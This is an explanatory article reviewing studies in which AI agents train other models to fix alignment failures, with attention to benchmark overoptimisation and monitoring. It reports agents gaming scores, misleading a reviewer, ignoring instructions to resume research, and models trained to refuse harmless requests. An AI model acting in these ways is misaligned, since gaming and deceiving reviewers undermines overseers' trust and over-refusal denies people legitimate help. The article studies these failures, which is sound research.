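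The researchers also evaluated each method on tests that the agents weren't optimising. One was a hidden benchmark for the same kind of failure, with different questions or a different format. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method on the leaderboard scored better on this benchmark than the untrained model. The researchers then selected one of the leading methods for each failure and ran Petri audits on the models trained with it. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

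These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the optimised benchmarks, because luck inflates the highest scores. If 150 equally good methods each receive a score with an independent random error of 4 percentage points, the highest-scoring one will look about 10 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They didn't use audit results to choose the methods, so the bias doesn't affect the audits.

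### A capability filter that missed a pattern

An agent could reduce misbehaviour by making the model worse at everything, so the researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

According to an appendix, this filter usually caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, with 200 or 300 questions per test. It let through the reward-hacking method that closed 96% of the headroom, though that method lowered the model's school mathematics score by 10 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

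Any one of the drops could be chance, but if training had no effect on instruction-following, ten drops out of ten would be about as unlikely as ten tails in a row, or roughly 1 in 1,000. The real probability is somewhat higher because some runs used the same model and all used the same questions. Still, the methods almost certainly reduced instruction-following, and a filter applied to one method at a time couldn't detect this.

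Anthropic's summary overstates the result by saying the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), no longer has "reliably" in its title and describes capability as "largely" preserved.

### Optimising one benchmark alone

In a further experiment, the researchers scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden benchmark from the main study. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%; the negative figure means the model got worse. A method can therefore pass one hidden test without fixing the wider problem. This is a reason for caution about the main results, which used only one hidden benchmark for each failure.

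The jailbreak version of the experiment had three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

The jailbreak teams also found that refusing everything is an easy way to score well. On HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6%. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

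The same problem limited two longer runs on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, twelve agents worked for a week on ten failures at once, optimising Petri audits directly. The best acceptable methods closed 21.6% and 38.7% of the headroom, as measured by a modified version of the score. Several submissions scored higher, but all of them refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Improving one kind of safety rarely made another much worse, but safety as a whole conflicted with helpfulness.

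### Where the audit stopped improving

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. The judge scored misbehaviour from 1 to 10, so lower is better.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
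| Selected as best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in the audit score came from moving up to the middle of the leaderboard. Above that, the benchmark score kept rising but the audit score barely changed. This could be the start of overoptimisation, but it could also mean that small models can't become much safer with 30 minutes of training, or that the returns diminish gradually. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

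A team could have got most of the benefit here by using the benchmarks to discard bad methods, but it would have learned very little from them about which of the top few methods was safest.

### The comparison with human researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the humans.

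But the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while each person submitted one to three. Untested ideas were also at a disadvantage because failing one benchmark reduced the whole score to zero. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the researchers couldn't find out why. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

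On deception, the average human idea closed 20% of the headroom, compared with an average of 85% for the agents over several runs. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human idea, which puts that idea at about 68%. Both methods centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. Claude's method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to respond to the statement's truth and not simply contradict whatever the user added.

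In another experiment, the researchers launched 30 new runs that each began with a human idea and 30 that didn't. Both groups reached similar scores, which suggests that a good first idea mattered less than being able to test and refine one many times. The result fits the claim that measurable targets are easier to optimise, and it means that people with the same scoring system might also have done much better.

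### Training a stronger model

In the trial most relevant to future systems, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method.

The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

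That figure compares different jobs, because the production procedure also has to address problems outside the ten Sonnet 5 worked on, such as political bias. In the main experiments, Petri was an independent check on methods that agents had developed using other benchmarks, but in this trial Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly, and the 65% refers to that same score. The trial therefore shows that a model can quickly improve a stronger model's audit results. It gives much less evidence about how the stronger model would behave elsewhere, or about whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, which the researchers didn't test.

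### Gaming in the second study and elsewhere

After the main runs, a monitor read the agents' work and reasoning and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10 it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and the researchers reported no flagged method as a winner.

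The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its cheating in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It introduces a benchmark for locating hacks in automated research and reports that current research agents weren't good enough at the task.

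*automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes similar behaviour in the team's experiments, where four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for about 16 hours. In one run, a language model judged a blog post that the agents were supposed to improve with new evidence. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the judge was noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score. The team told them to return to research, but they prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. The team had also told the agents which conclusion to argue for, which may have led them to take the task less seriously.

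In the team's most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. Their first attempts already achieved the maximum score, so the score was useless for ranking their methods. The agents then invented harder tests and used these to improve their methods. A second run went much the same way. These results suggest that a score can distract agents from research they are able to do, though two runs on one task can't show that agents generally do better research without one.

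### Whether evaluation is the new bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their results support this for problems that already have a score. Agents produced hundreds of ideas cheaply, and the researchers' hardest job was making sure that a high score reflected real progress.

This only partly answers the original claim. People who think alignment lags because it is hard to measure would also say that good measurements are the bottleneck. The disagreement is about how many alignment targets can be measured well. For their ten failures, Chen and colleagues could choose from benchmarks that other researchers had already built, and check each candidate by reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers. Creating a benchmark for a new problem takes more judgement. *Aligning Autoresearch*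 found that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas.

Anthropic suggests that if agents discover a weak-to-strong method that works in many areas, developers could use it to train models to judge fuzzy research and provide the scores it lacks. But it would be hard to know whether the method had worked. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers for their code task, so they could see that their second idea failed there. On a fuzzy task with no reliable answers, the same failure could go unnoticed, and agents would then optimise scores from a bad judge.

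Chen and colleagues also raise the problem of slow feedback. Their agents could try so many ideas because each one needed only half an hour of training and a short evaluation. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each trial took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days for 150 trials, compared with about two days in the main study. More agents could run more trials at once, but they would still have to wait three days to learn from each result. The researchers therefore accept that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They hope to reduce the delay by training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

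Neither study measures that difference in speed, because neither gave the agents a capability problem to solve with the same budget. Both also leave out the research that worries critics most. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, while Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks could show whether a fix worked. The agents' success is therefore compatible with the critics' argument. However, the improvements carried over to hidden benchmarks and audits, which is evidence against the broader view that any alignment score will immediately stop reflecting behaviour once it is optimised.

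Agents also have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the history of earlier AI systems to forecast which failures the next generation will have. They also propose building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Someone would have to notice the failure before the tool could be used. The forecasts would probably be least reliable for failures unlike any in earlier systems, which are also the ones that would have no benchmark ready.
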